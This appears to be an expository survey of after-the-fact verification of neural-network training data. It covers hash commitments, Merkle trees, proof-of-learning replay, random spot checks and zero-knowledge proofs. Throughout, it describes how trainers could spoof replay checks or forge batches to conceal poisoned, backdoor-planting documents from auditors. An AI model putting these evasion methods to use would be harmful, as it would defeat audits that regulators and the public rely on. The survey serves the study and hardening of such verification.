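# Verifying after the fact which data a neural network was trained on

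## What is claimed, who checks it, and what they can see

Training-data verification means finding out which data a neural network was trained on, after the training is done. The trainer makes a claim about the data, and a verifier tries to confirm or refute it. The verifier may be a regulator, a customer, another government or a member of the public. Computer scientists have tried repeating parts of the training, attaching cryptographic certificates to it, running it on secure hardware, and running statistical tests on the finished model.

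Suppose a developer releases the weights of a language model, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Security researchers have circulated a list of poisoned documents, which are web pages written to make a model trained on them misbehave whenever a certain rare phrase appears. The developer says that the training data contained none of them. These documents are the flagged source, and the question is whether anyone outside the company can confirm that the model never learned from them.

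### Why the weights do not settle it

A training program usually starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. At each step it takes a batch of examples, works out for every weight which way to nudge it so that the model's average error on the batch goes down, and nudges all the weights at once. In the simplest version, step i turns the weights w_i into

w_{i+1} = w_i − η · g_i

where g_i, the gradient, is the direction in which the error on the batch rises fastest, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the nudge. The final weights are the starting weights plus the sum of all the nudges, and a sum does not reveal what somebody added up to get it. Each nudge is itself an average over a batch, so any one document disappears into a mixture twice.

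In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) trained a small language model of 124 million weights in 18,000 steps, with 491,520 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each step. The total was about 8.8 billion tokens, or about 71 per weight, which is far more text than the weights can store. A poisoned page of 500 tokens would have made up about a thousandth of one step.

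### Why a published dataset or hash does not settle it either

If the developer published the dataset, anyone could search it for the poisoned documents. But finding none would not show that the model was trained without them, because there is no proof that the published files are the full training set. The developer may have trained on a larger collection and published only the clean part.

Publishing a hash has the same weakness. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long, and nobody can feasibly find two different files that give the same string. A trainer who publishes a dataset's hash before training can't secretly swap the dataset afterwards, because the new file would give a different string. This is the simplest kind of commitment, a short value published in advance that fixes something without showing it. Designers usually mix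 in random bits, called a salt, so that outsiders can't guess the contents by hashing likely candidates. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for auditing fine-tuning that a client has outsourced, uses a fresh 256-bit salt for the record of every training step.

A Merkle tree lets a verifier check that one document belongs to a training set of billions without seeing the others. Suppose the set has four documents, A, B, C and D. The trainer hashes each one to get h(A), h(B), h(C) and h(D), then hashes h(A) together with h(B) to get h(AB), and h(C) together with h(D) to get h(CD). Hashing h(AB) together with h(CD) gives the root, which is all the trainer publishes. To prove later that C belongs to the set, the trainer gives the verifier C, h(D) and h(AB). The verifier hashes C, hashes the result together with h(D), hashes h(AB) together with that result, and compares the final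 hash with the published root. Documents A, B and D stay private. The proof needs one hash per level of the tree, so a set of a billion documents requires about thirty.

Proving that a document is absent from the tree is harder. The trainer can sort the leaves by hash and show the two adjacent leaves between which the flagged document's hash would fall. This works only if somebody has checked that the whole tree is sorted, and it rules out only exact copies, since changing one comma produces an entirely different hash.

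Even a perfect tree describes only the dataset, not the training run. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a ledger that records the documents used in each training step and a commitment to the resulting weights. It concedes that checking the ledger shows that the records are intact, but not that the training was done correctly. Xia and colleagues say much the same of their own hashes. A verifier still needs evidence that training on the committed data produced the committed weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit in which the trainer commits to both the data and the weights, then supplies a cryptographic proof of this. Replaying parts of the training is another way to provide such evidence.

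### Three claims

A trainer might make three kinds of claims about its data. An inclusion claim is that the trainer used certain data, such as a set of safety examples that a regulator requires. An exclusion claim is that the trainer did not use certain data, as in the statement about the poisoned documents. An exhaustiveness claim is that the trainer used nothing beyond what it declared.

In practice, a verifier can rarely establish exclusion without exhaustiveness, although exclusion seems the more modest claim. Let D be the declared data, U any undeclared data, and F the flagged source. The model learned from both D and U, so F was excluded only if it overlaps with neither. The verifier can search D but not U, because it has never seen U and doesn't know whether it exists. To get from "F is not in D" to "the model never learned from F", the verifier has to assume that U is empty, which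 is the exhaustiveness claim. This assumption is stronger than strictly necessary, since U might be harmless, but the verifier can't tell whether it is without looking inside.

The only way around this is to find evidence in the model itself that it was not trained on the dataset. Most statistical tests on finished models can't provide that evidence. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* that when existing tests fail to detect training on a dataset, this is not evidence that the trainer left it out. Their test, PRISM, looks for positive evidence that the dataset was left out. It ranks the documents by how poorly the model under suspicion predicts them, and compares that ranking with one from a reference model that was not trained on them. If neither model was trained on the documents, the two rankings should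 be mostly similar, while training on the documents changes the ranking.

PRISM tests a collection of perhaps a hundred documents rather than a single page, and it needs a reference model known not to have been trained on them. Shetty and colleagues suggest choosing a model whose training data ends before the documents were published. That is reasonable for news articles or scientific papers, but it could be hard for poisoned data planted on the web at an unknown date.

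If training began from the weights of an older model, an exhaustive account of the training data must also include the data that model was trained on. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes monitoring large training runs through the chips they use, notes that a trainer could report one long run as several short ones, each "initialized" where the previous one stopped. A verifier who saw only the last of these would find nothing wrong.

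An exhaustive account of one model's training data covers much less than an exhaustive account of a company's training runs. Shavit encourages companies to publish hashed records of their large runs, but grants that this would not show that they hadn't also trained something else in secret. His plan for catching forbidden runs applies the argument about D and U to runs instead of data. The verifier shows that no forbidden run took place partly by establishing which runs did, and so needs an account of every chip.

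### Who checks, and with what access

Shavit considers two main kinds of verifier, a government that oversees companies on its own territory and a government or international body that checks on other states. The first can demand records and punish refusal. Shetty and colleagues write about publishers in copyright disputes and firms that want to know a model's legal risk before adopting it. These publishers and firms generally see much less. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, distinguish releases with open training, open weights and interface-only access. The same three levels apply to verification generally.

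With full-transcript access, the verifier receives the data in the order it was used, the settings, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. The settings include the random seeds, which determine the program's random choices, so the same seed gives the same shuffling of the data and the same starting weights. Resuming training from a checkpoint requires more than the weights, so Xia and colleagues also store the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generator, and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data. If any of these is missing, a replay can drift from the original run even though the saved weights looked fine.

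*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model whose makers publicly released nearly all of this: the complete pretraining dataset, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Few companies would give a competitor that much. Choi and colleagues therefore assume that the trainer trusts the verifier with its secrets, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has the trainer's side give the transcript to a data center that both parties trust, which re-runs part of the training.

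A verifier with only the weights can run the model freely and inspect its internals, but has no record of how it was trained. The weights retain some training text nearly word for word, and a verifier can sometimes extract it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) does this for passages from books. Where the developer has not disclosed the training data, it makes claims only about the individual passages, not whole books. Even a verbatim passage is not conclusive evidence, because the experiments in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) produced models that completed chosen texts exactly even though a filter had kept those sequences out of the training data. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) concludes that where near-duplicates of a record may exist,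 an auditor with only the model should decline to say whether the trainer used that exact record, and should turn to outside records such as signed manifests or access logs.

With only query access, the verifier sends text to the model and reads the output. Some commercial services also return the probabilities the model gave to each token, which PRISM requires, but others return only the answer.

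### Checking at random

Even with the full transcript, repeating the whole of training is too expensive to do often, so verifiers check a sample of steps. Suppose the transcript contains k false steps, steps in which the recorded data does not produce the recorded change in the weights. The verifier checks each step independently with probability p, and a check never misses a false step. One false step escapes with probability 1 − p. All k escape with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching the trainer is therefore

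1 − (1 − p)^k

If a verifier checks each step independently with a probability of 5 percent and five steps are false, the chance of checking at least one false step is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 22.6 percent. A verifier who draws a fixed number of different steps does slightly better. If k of the N steps are false and the verifier draws s, the exact chance is 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For 200 steps and 10 checks, Xia and colleagues get 5.00, 22.83 and 40.85 percent for one, five and ten false steps.

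The formula holds only if the trainer has committed to every step before the draw and can't predict the draw. Otherwise the trainer could repair the steps that will be checked. Replay can also do better than the formula suggests, because a verifier who starts from a checkpoint and works forward to the chosen step passes through the steps in between and may find a false one.

Random checks are powerful against large-scale cheating. If a verifier checks 1 percent of steps, as Liu and Sharma do in their experiments, it has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of about 300 false steps, but only a 1 percent chance of catching a single false step. Data poisoning tends to be closer to the single-step case, because work cited by Liu and Sharma found that attacking a language model takes a near-constant number of poisoned samples. One step of the 124-million-weight model described above had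 room for nearly 500 documents of a thousand tokens each. Poison may not work when it is packed into one step, but these figures don't rule it out.

The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on what the trainer stands to lose. Shavit and Choi et al. both assume what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a trainer who will cheat only while expecting to look honest. A 23 percent risk of being caught might well deter a company that faces a ruinous fine, but probably not someone who planted a backdoor and has no reputation to protect.

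### What would count as a proof

Choi and colleagues put the verifier's goal into a definition, which they call Proof-of-Training-Data. Let D* be the dataset that the trainer really used, M* the settings, W* the final weights and J* the supporting evidence, in practice the series of checkpoints. A valid protocol has to meet two conditions:

- An honest trainer passes. Given D*, M*, J* and W*, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
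- A dishonest trainer fails. Whatever feasible computation the trainer uses to produce a false dataset D ≠ D*, with settings M and evidence J to match, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − δ₂.

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half. The requirements are probabilistic because the verifier checks at random and because the same training steps, run twice on ordinary hardware, give slightly different weights. The condition on cheats covers even trainers who would use more computing power on the lie than they used to train the model.

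Choi and colleagues argue that a protocol needs two properties to meet the definition. Uniqueness means that the trainer can't find a second dataset that would honestly lead to the same final weights under the permitted training procedure. Faithfulness means that the verifier detects checkpoints that could not have come from training on the declared data. Without faithfulness, the developer in the example could invent checkpoints to go with a clean dataset, undetected. If uniqueness failed instead, the developer could declare a clean dataset that really does lead to the released weights and supply real checkpoints, so a verifier who replayed every step would find nothing wrong.

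Uniqueness is impossible unless the protocol restricts which training runs count as legitimate. The easiest false transcript lists the final weights as the starting weights, with no training in between. Choi and colleagues therefore require the starting weights and the order of the data to come from a seed computed from the dataset.

The definition also counts every difference between D and D*, down to one document. Nobody can check for differences that small without a great deal of computing power. Choi and colleagues point out that if a government re-ran everything, its audits would use as much computing power as all AI developers together use for training. They accept that any practical check will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in a few items, and they design their own tests to catch lies about a substantial fraction of the data. A set of poisoned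 documents is only a few items, so these checks would almost certainly miss it.

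## Proof-of-learning: replaying saved checkpoints

The practice of checking a training run by repeating parts of it goes back to *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which aimed to settle disputes over who owns a model, not to find out what data it had learned from. Someone who copies a company's weights and claims to have trained the model himself has skipped the large amount of computing that training takes. Jia and colleagues therefore looked for a record that would be hard to produce without doing that work. They also had in mind companies that train models on other people's machines and want to know that the work was done properly.

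The security argument assumes the attacker is a thief who has the final weights, the dataset and the settings, but not the checkpoints or the random choices made during training. He wants to produce a convincing record with less computation than training took. The developer in the poisoned-documents example, however, trained the model and has every checkpoint, and it wants to hide some of the data rather than save computation.

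### What the trainer records

During training, the trainer keeps four lists, with an entry for every step:

- **Weights:** a full copy of the model every k steps, with blanks in between.
- **Data indices:** which examples from the dataset went into each batch.
- **Data signatures:** a hash of the examples in each batch, so that the trainer can't substitute others later.
- **Settings:** the learning rate, the optimizer, the model's architecture and so on.

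The trainer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp. A thief then can't copy the record or pretend to have published it first. The trainer can keep the dataset private until the verifier asks for particular batches, which the verifier compares with the hashes.

The weights take up most of the storage. In one of their experiments, Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights, for 200 epochs (passes through the dataset) of 390 steps each. At four bytes per weight, saving one checkpoint per epoch takes about 216 megabytes in total, and saving one per step takes about 84 gigabytes.

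The verifier also has to check that the recorded training began from random weights. Otherwise the thief could present the stolen weights as a random start, train for a few more steps, and hand over a genuine record of those steps. Jia and colleagues test statistically whether each layer's starting weights look like draws from the distribution that the trainer named. On average, seven training steps on ResNet-20, or one on the larger ResNet-50, were enough to make at least one layer fail the test.

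A model built on an existing model needs training records for both, and errors add up along such a chain. If a verifier accepts each honest record with 95 percent probability, it accepts an honest chain of five records only about 77 percent of the time.

### Replay, and why it needs a tolerance

To check a segment, the verifier loads the checkpoint W_t, fetches the batches listed for the next k steps, and trains on them with the recorded settings. This gives the verifier's own version of the next checkpoint, W′_{t+k}. The segment passes if

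d(W′_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) ≤ δ

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and δ is the tolerance.

The tolerance δ can't be zero because the chips used for training may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the order matter. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 if the computer adds the 1 first, and 1 if it does the subtraction first. A rounding difference barely changes a single step, but the next step starts from slightly different weights, and the differences grow.

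Jia and colleagues measured how far a replayed training run drifts from the original. They replayed a full ResNet-20 run on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order. They compared the drift with d_ref, the distance between two models trained independently on the same data. After 78,000 steps, the replayed model was 0.955 d_ref from the original, almost as far as an independently trained model would be. When they replayed one step at a time, the error was only about 0.001 d_ref. Restricting the software to deterministic operations reduced the full-run error to 0.569 d_ref, but it slowed training, lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and didn't help with ResNet-50.

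The verifier therefore replays short segments and chooses a tolerance between the two extremes:

max_t ε(t) < δ < d_ref

ε(t) is the error in replaying an honest segment that starts at step t. In these experiments, saving a checkpoint about once per epoch was frequent enough to leave a gap. The right value of δ depends on the hardware, architecture, dataset, learning settings and k, so someone has to calibrate it before the check.

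The verifier accepts any result within δ of its own, even one that honest training could not have produced. A tighter tolerance leaves less room for false records but rejects more honest ones. OPEN-1B's training is bitwise reproducible, which avoids this tradeoff.

### Checking only the largest updates

To avoid repeating all of the training, Jia and colleagues have the verifier measure how far the weights moved between successive checkpoints. The verifier then replays only the Q intervals in each epoch where they moved most. If an epoch has S steps and a checkpoint is saved every k steps, this repeats a fraction Qk/S of the training. With 390 steps per epoch, a checkpoint at every step, and Q = 5, the fraction is 5/390, or about 1.3 percent. With one checkpoint per epoch, a single check per epoch repeats the entire run. Saving fewer checkpoints therefore reduces storage but increases the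 computation needed for verification.

Even a light check can expose most of a private dataset. Over E epochs, the expected share of the data that the verifier sees is

1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E

which for 200 epochs and 1.3 percent of the steps comes to about 92 percent. A trainer who went through the data only once would reveal just the 1.3 percent.

The verifier checks the largest movements to catch a particular fraud, in which the thief splices together two short, genuine training runs, one from a random start and one from the stolen weights. The only false step is the jump between them. A verifier that checked 200 of the 78,000 steps at random would have a 1 in 390 chance of hitting the jump. But the jump is about as long as d_ref, far longer than any real update in the experiments, so a verifier that checks the largest movement in each epoch finds it.

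Jia and colleagues recognized that a cheat who knows Q can exploit their rule by including Q genuine but unusually large updates in every epoch, which use up all the verifier's checks. They suggested raising Q, adding some random checks, or testing the model's accuracy at intervals.

### Four kinds of spoof

Jia and colleagues sort spoofs by what the thief ends up with:

- A **retraining-based** spoof is an exact copy of the original record.
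- A **stochastic** spoof is a different record, but a valid one, in which real training leads to the stolen weights.
- A **structurally correct** spoof contains false steps and passes anyway.
- A **distillation-based** spoof is a valid record for a slightly altered model that performs as well as the stolen one.

"Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice" calls a spoof dishonest only if it takes less computation than training. Its main argument against low-computation stochastic spoofs is that a thief would have to run training backwards from the final weights, and undoing each step requires at least checking the answer, which takes as much computation as a training step. The paper offers this as a conjecture, supported by experiments in which reversing 50 steps produced weights that failed the test for a random start.

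### How cheaply the check can be fooled

All seven authors then joined Congyu Fang in attacking their own scheme. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues trained the same models as before: ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They produced structurally correct spoofs by breaking two assumptions.

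The assumption that a fixed tolerance separates honest noise from cheating fails when every recorded weight change is much smaller than the tolerance, because the recorded and replayed weights are then bound to be close. Such a record can list batches that have nothing to do with the model. With the tolerance δ set to 0.008, these spoofs passed on both datasets even though the verifier replayed every update.

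The spoofs also needed very little computing. Fang and colleagues measure computing in forward passes, which are runs of the model on a batch without any learning. A training step takes the equivalent of about three. The spoof takes at most one for each interval between checkpoints, so with ten steps per interval it needs no more than about a thirtieth of the computing of honest training. Fang and colleagues describe the computing needed as near zero, since the only work is one arithmetic operation per weight.

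The other assumption is that the updates the verifier checks are representative of the rest. When the verifier checked five updates per epoch (Q = 5), the cheat could always steer it to five genuine ones. The cheat needed real training only for those five and did little more than fill in weights for the false ones. The spoof failed only if the verifier checked more updates than the cheat expected.

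An earlier attack by Zhang and colleagues also exploited the tolerance. Fang and colleagues found that this attack depended on weak verifier settings and that a verifier could stop it by placing checkpoints closer together.

Fang and colleagues did find a better tolerance. Let g be the recorded movement and g′ the replayed one. Instead of a fixed δ, the verifier requires

‖g − g′‖ < min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

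The difference between the two movements, g and g′, must be smaller than either of them. In a triangle formed by g, g′ and their difference, the difference is then the shortest side, so the angle between g and g′ is less than 60 degrees. The two movements must therefore point in roughly the same direction, however small they are. In the experiments, this rule rejected the spoofs made of tiny movements and still passed a model trained honestly with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual. It does not detect false updates that the verifier never replays.

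### Why nobody has proved a repaired version secure

Fang and colleagues conclude that proving the scheme secure would require answers to open questions about deep learning. They show that a smallest workable tolerance exists for any required rate of accepting honest steps, but nobody knows how to calculate it because the noise depends on the hardware and software. Nobody knows how to choose a small set of updates whose correctness guarantees that of the rest either, which would require knowing which updates the final model depended on.

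The hardest problem with stochastic spoofs is whether someone who knows the final weights could find a genuine training path to them with less computation than training takes. Anyone who fully trains a simple model with a single best solution arrives at the same weights, but neural networks have many good solutions. When Fang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 repeatedly, changing only the random choices, the resulting weight vectors were on average 71.5 units apart, though each was about 55.5 units long. A thief is therefore very unlikely to reach the stolen weights by luck, but this doesn't rule out a shortcut.

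Fang and colleagues looked for a shortcut for moving a model's weights toward those of a stolen model, but didn't find one. They tried each training image separately, starting from either a fresh model or one already trained to imitate the stolen model, and no image moved the weights closer. Artificial data didn't work either, because getting closer to the target tended to conflict with ordinary learning. They believe no such shortcut exists at present, but warn that advances in learning theory might lead to one.

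### Making cheating unprofitable

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tries to make cheating unprofitable rather than to catch every cheat. It proposes paying people to train models, as a useful replacement for the puzzles that computers solve to secure Bitcoin. It assumes that trainers are rational and cheat only to save computation.

The system assigns the random seed, so the trainer and the verifier process the same batches in the same order and should get the same result. The trainer publishes a hash of the weights after each stage of training. The verifier waits until then to reveal which stages it has secretly drawn at random, and it replays those. The trainer therefore can't predict which stages will be checked, and in principle the verifier doesn't have to allow for any difference between the results. Zhao and colleagues admit that different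 machines may still round differently, so they propose using high precision and allowing only a difference too small to exploit.

In the simplest case, with an honest verifier, no rival trainers and no fines, a trainer who does a fraction ρ of the work faces an expected profit of roughly

ρ^α · R − ρ · M

where α is the number of stages checked, R the reward and M the cost of honest training. Suppose M is 1 and R is 2, the ratio that Zhao and colleagues use in their experiments. An honest trainer earns 1. One who skips a tenth of the work and faces two checks can expect 0.81 × 2 − 0.9, or 0.72. Bigger frauds do worse, so a few checks are enough. Zhao and colleagues prove that the number of checks need only grow with the logarithm of the number of stages, and that it can stay constant if trainers put down a deposit that they lose when caught.

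The scheme also addresses a problem on the verifier's side. If it works, nobody cheats, so a verifier can save money by approving everything without checking it. Trainers therefore plant harmless deviations by training some stages with a different assigned seed, and verifiers earn rewards for reporting them. This version relies on several verifiers, most of them honest. In tests on small image tasks with 1,000 stages, only partial cheating succeeded, at a rate that depended on the settings.

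Partial cheating is the main concern with poisoned data. If one of 1,000 stages used undeclared poison and the verifier checks 50, the trainer escapes detection 95 percent of the time. With the same reward and cost, the expected profit falls from 1 to about 0.9, which is enough to deter a trainer motivated by profit, but probably not a saboteur. Zhao and colleagues discuss additional defenses against irrational attackers, but their main theorem covers only trainers who want the reward.

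### Choosing between rival owners

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, return to the ownership dispute. They consider the weakness in replay-based schemes still unrepaired, and they formally define what a thief can and can't do. Their thief knows more than the one in the original scheme, since he has the training data and even the random seed. But they assume he can't find a training method that takes less computation than the owner's unless the stolen model is built into the method. They also assume he can't find data that produces a chosen update with less computation than it takes to run that training step.

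Chang and colleagues' verifier doesn't need the training data. It takes a stretch of the recorded checkpoints and constructs artificial data that would move a model along the same path. It then trains new models on the artificial data and tests them on real examples. If the path came from genuine learning, the new models should learn something useful from the artificial data. The verifier accepts the claimant whose record leads to the highest average accuracy. Chang and colleagues report that this identified the true owner even under attacks that had defeated earlier schemes.

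The method is much better suited to a court dispute between two claimants than to checking a single developer's statement about its data. Artificial data that resembles ordinary web text would show that the model learned from such text, but would not rule out a few poisoned pages in the training data.

### A developer willing to spend more

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a thief with unlimited resources would succeed, since he could search through all possible records until he found one that ended at the stolen model. They set this case aside because he would do better to train a model honestly. Jia and colleagues reason the same way when they require a successful spoof to take at least as much computation as training, so a spoof that takes ten times as much meets their requirement.

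This makes sense for theft, but not for a developer who is hiding a flagged source. Training again on clean data would give the developer a different model, but it needs a clean history for the weights it has already released. If the alternative is a ban or a ruinous lawsuit, that history may be worth far more than the original training run. The developer also starts with the real checkpoints and random seeds, so most of its false transcript can be true. Choi and colleagues' definition of a valid protocol covers this case. The problem of data forging is whether such a developer could find another dataset that accounts for the same weights.

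## Data forging: whether another dataset could explain the same model

Replaying a training record shows that the declared data could have produced the recorded weights, but not that no other data could have. In data forging, a trainer declares a dataset that accounts for the same checkpoints but isn't the one they used, such as a clean dataset in place of a poisoned one. Replay can therefore support a claim that the declared data is complete only if forging is hard.

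### Two batches with the same gradient

Each training step averages the gradients of the examples in a batch, and different sets of numbers can have the same average. Take a model with two weights, w and b, that predicts y as wx + b, and measure the error as half the squared difference between the prediction and the true y. Let r = wx + b − y, the amount by which the prediction is too high. The gradient for b is then r, and the gradient for w is r·x. Starting from w = 1 and b = 0, three batches of two examples give:

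| Batch | Examples (x, y) | Average gradient for w | Average gradient for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) and (1, −3) | 3 | 2.5 |
| B | (3, 2) and (1, −2) | 3 | 2 |
| C | (0, −2) and (2, −1) | 3 | 2.5 |

If a trainer used A and declared B, a verifier would notice that b was wrong. C would match on both weights, because with a learning rate of 0.1, A and C both move the model to w = 0.7 and b = −0.25, even though they have no examples in common. Forging gets harder with each additional weight the batch has to match, and real networks have thousands to billions of weights, but larger batches make it easier because they contain more examples to vary.

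### Why the weights can't define what was left out

The problem first came up in machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained model forget particular data, for instance after someone withdraws consent. The exact method is to retrain without the data. Methods that need less computation edit the weights and count as successful if the result is close to what retraining would have given. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) objected that if training can reach the same weights with and without a data point x, the same model counts as having both learned and forgotten x. A trainer could then meet a request to forget x by doing nothing.

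The same argument applies to training records. A trainer who wants to hide having used an example x can keep every real checkpoint and replace only the batches that contained x. The false record passes if training on each replacement batch gives a result within the verifier's tolerance of the next real checkpoint. Each step starts from a real checkpoint, so the errors don't build up.

Large batches help the forger because averages of many examples vary less. If single-example updates have total variance σ², the chance that the update from a random batch of b examples is at least t away from the mean is at most σ²/(bt²). Two large batches from the same source therefore probably give updates that are close to the mean and so to each other. Thudi and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance above zero, a trainer who can choose the batch size and draw new data without limit can almost always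 enlarge its dataset into one that a completely separate dataset can forge. This doesn't show that a forgery exists for a particular finished run, whose batch size is already fixed. They also note that their proof doesn't show what the forged data look like.

One test of data forging used LeNet-5, a small image classifier, trained on the MNIST collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. The researchers removed one image and searched the remaining images for a replacement batch. With batches of 1,000, the forged step ended about 10⁻⁶ from the recorded weights. When they drew the replacements from only 1,000 images, the error was larger but still below 10⁻⁴. For each step it replaces, the search computes one gradient per candidate batch. An epoch has 60 steps at this batch size, so hiding one image takes less computation than retraining only if the search tries fewer than 60 candidates per step.

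Thudi and colleagues conclude that a trainer's only auditable claim is that it followed a particular procedure designed for outside inspection. The developer either trained on the poisoned documents or did not, but the weights and checkpoints may not be enough to determine which. Finding a clean dataset that accounts for the weights would not make the model safe, because the weights, and any backdoor in them, would be unchanged.

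### Comparing forged records with real rounding noise

An error of 10⁻⁶ helps a forger only if honest replays produce errors of about the same size. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured both forging and replay errors in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. They trained four models, with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights, on census tables, images and film reviews. They recomputed every recorded step ten times and kept the largest error.

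In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, honest errors on the original type of chip never exceeded about 10⁻⁶, and model size and batch size made little difference. For LeNet on MNIST, they were around 10⁻⁸. By that measure, the errors in Thudi and colleagues' forgeries were about 100 times too large, though the two experiments aren't exactly comparable.

Suliman and colleagues then ran the existing forging attacks on their own records. When the attack had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in 32-bit and float16 training. In bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format, it was still about 100 times the largest honest error.

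Replacing one example in a batch was easier but unpredictable. The error ranged from about ten times the honest noise to nearly 100,000 times, depending on the example and the stage of training. In bfloat16, with one example in 100 replaced, the error was sometimes no larger than the noise. It tended to rise with the model's loss on the example, which measures how badly the model predicts it. An example the model already predicts well has a small gradient, so removing it changes little. Early in training, or with an unusual example, the attacks often found no good substitute.

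A few poisoned documents in a large batch are closer to the single-example case. In the 124-million-weight language model described earlier, a forger might need to replace only one of the nearly 500 documents in a step. But the model would probably predict a document built around a rare phrase poorly the first time it appeared, which should make that step hard to forge. Suliman and colleagues didn't test poisoned text or models of that size.

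They conclude that an informed verifier can detect the existing attacks, but choosing the tolerance is difficult. Replaying LeNet's training on a different type of chip raised the honest error from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷. With software settings that force a fixed order of operations, the error was zero on the same type of chip but rose to 10⁻⁶ between types. A verifier who calibrates the tolerance on one type of chip may therefore reject an honest trainer who used another.

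Baluta and colleagues argued in 2023 that verifiers should accept no error, since the same software, hardware and random seeds should reproduce a run exactly. They proved that the existing attacks couldn't meet that standard. Suliman and colleagues agree that a zero-error standard may be necessary where the stakes are high, but consider it unrealistic when the original hardware isn't available.

### Forgeries with no error

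If two batches had exactly the same gradient, even a strict tolerance wouldn't distinguish them. Suliman and colleagues show that this can't happen with batches of one example in fully connected networks, where each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. The gradient for a neuron's bias is the error signal that reaches the neuron, and the gradient for its incoming weights is that signal times the input. Wherever the signal isn't zero, dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the input, so different inputs must give different gradients.

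With larger batches, exact matches can exist. Suppose each of b examples has d input values, and the first hidden layer has d₁ neurons. A forger who changes the inputs but keeps the labels has d·b numbers to choose. Keeping the first layer's gradient the same imposes d·d₁ equations, and keeping its output the same for every example imposes d₁·b. If

d·b > d₁(d + b)

there are more unknowns than equations, and infinitely many altered batches give exactly the same gradient. For MNIST images, with 784 pixels, and a first layer of 100 neurons, this takes a batch of at least 115. If the first layer has at least as many neurons as the input has values, the condition never holds, though other kinds of forgery might still exist.

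These solutions can contain any real numbers, whereas an ordinary digital image allows only 256 brightness levels for each pixel. A verifier can reject a record that lists impossible images. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find a valid solution and conjecture that none may be feasible, but they haven't proved it. Text is similarly restricted because a document must consist of whole tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

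### How rare forging points are

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, take a geometric approach. They consider all the data points whose gradient is within ε of the gradient of the point to be replaced, and ask how much of the space of possible data these points occupy. For linear regression with d inputs, in a region of radius R, the share is at most

d/(d − 1) · ε/R²

With ten inputs, R = 10 and ε = 0.01, this is about one part in 9,000. For small enough ε, the share shrinks at least as fast as ε^d.

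For a wider class of models, the bound shrinks as ε^((d−r)/2), where r is the largest number of independent directions in which changing the data point barely changes its gradient. If d is 10 and r is 2, making ε ten times smaller makes the bound 10,000 times smaller. The result requires the loss function to be smooth and r to be less than d throughout the region. Dixit and colleagues extend the result to batches and show that, under reasonable assumptions about the data, a randomly drawn point is very unlikely to be a forgery.

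They acknowledge that r can be hard to determine. At a fixed ε, the bound also grows without limit as the data dimension increases, so for images or long documents it may be uninformative unless the tolerance is extremely small. This result is consistent with the earlier theorem because that theorem fixes the tolerance and lets the batches grow, whereas this one fixes the target and shrinks the tolerance.

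Rare points can be easy to find. The solutions of x + y = 10 have zero area in the plane, but anyone can write one down. Dixit and colleagues concede this for linear regression, where a forger can just solve the equations. They argue that deliberately constructed points would look unusual and that statistical tests on the batches could expose them. That may often be true, but it doesn't follow from rarity alone, since a solution like x = 4, y = 6 looks ordinary.

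### Why a proof of correct computation isn't enough

A zero-knowledge proof of training can show that a series of training steps on committed data produced the committed weights, without revealing either. The verifier no longer has to allow for rounding noise. But a trainer can choose forged batches, train on them, and truthfully prove it. The resulting model is nearly the same as one trained on the data the trainer claims to have left out. Forging is much harder if the weights are already public, because the proof has to end at exactly those weights. A trainer who hasn't released anything yet can release the weights from the forged run.

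*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds restrictions on the choice of batches to a proof of retraining. A verifiable random function, which produces random-looking numbers and a proof that they were computed correctly, selects the examples in each batch. For a dataset of 1,024 examples with one deleted, a trainer free to choose any ten examples has about 3.3 × 10²³ possible batches. The random function gives it only about 103 per epoch. If each batch had, for illustration, a one-in-a-million chance of being a usable forgery, the chance of finding one among those 103 would be about 0.01 percent, while a trainer choosing freely would almost certainly have one available. The paper leaves the real probability for approximate forgeries as an open problem. The protection also depends on the trainer committing to the dataset and its order before learning the random numbers,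 because otherwise it could arrange the examples to get the batches it wants.

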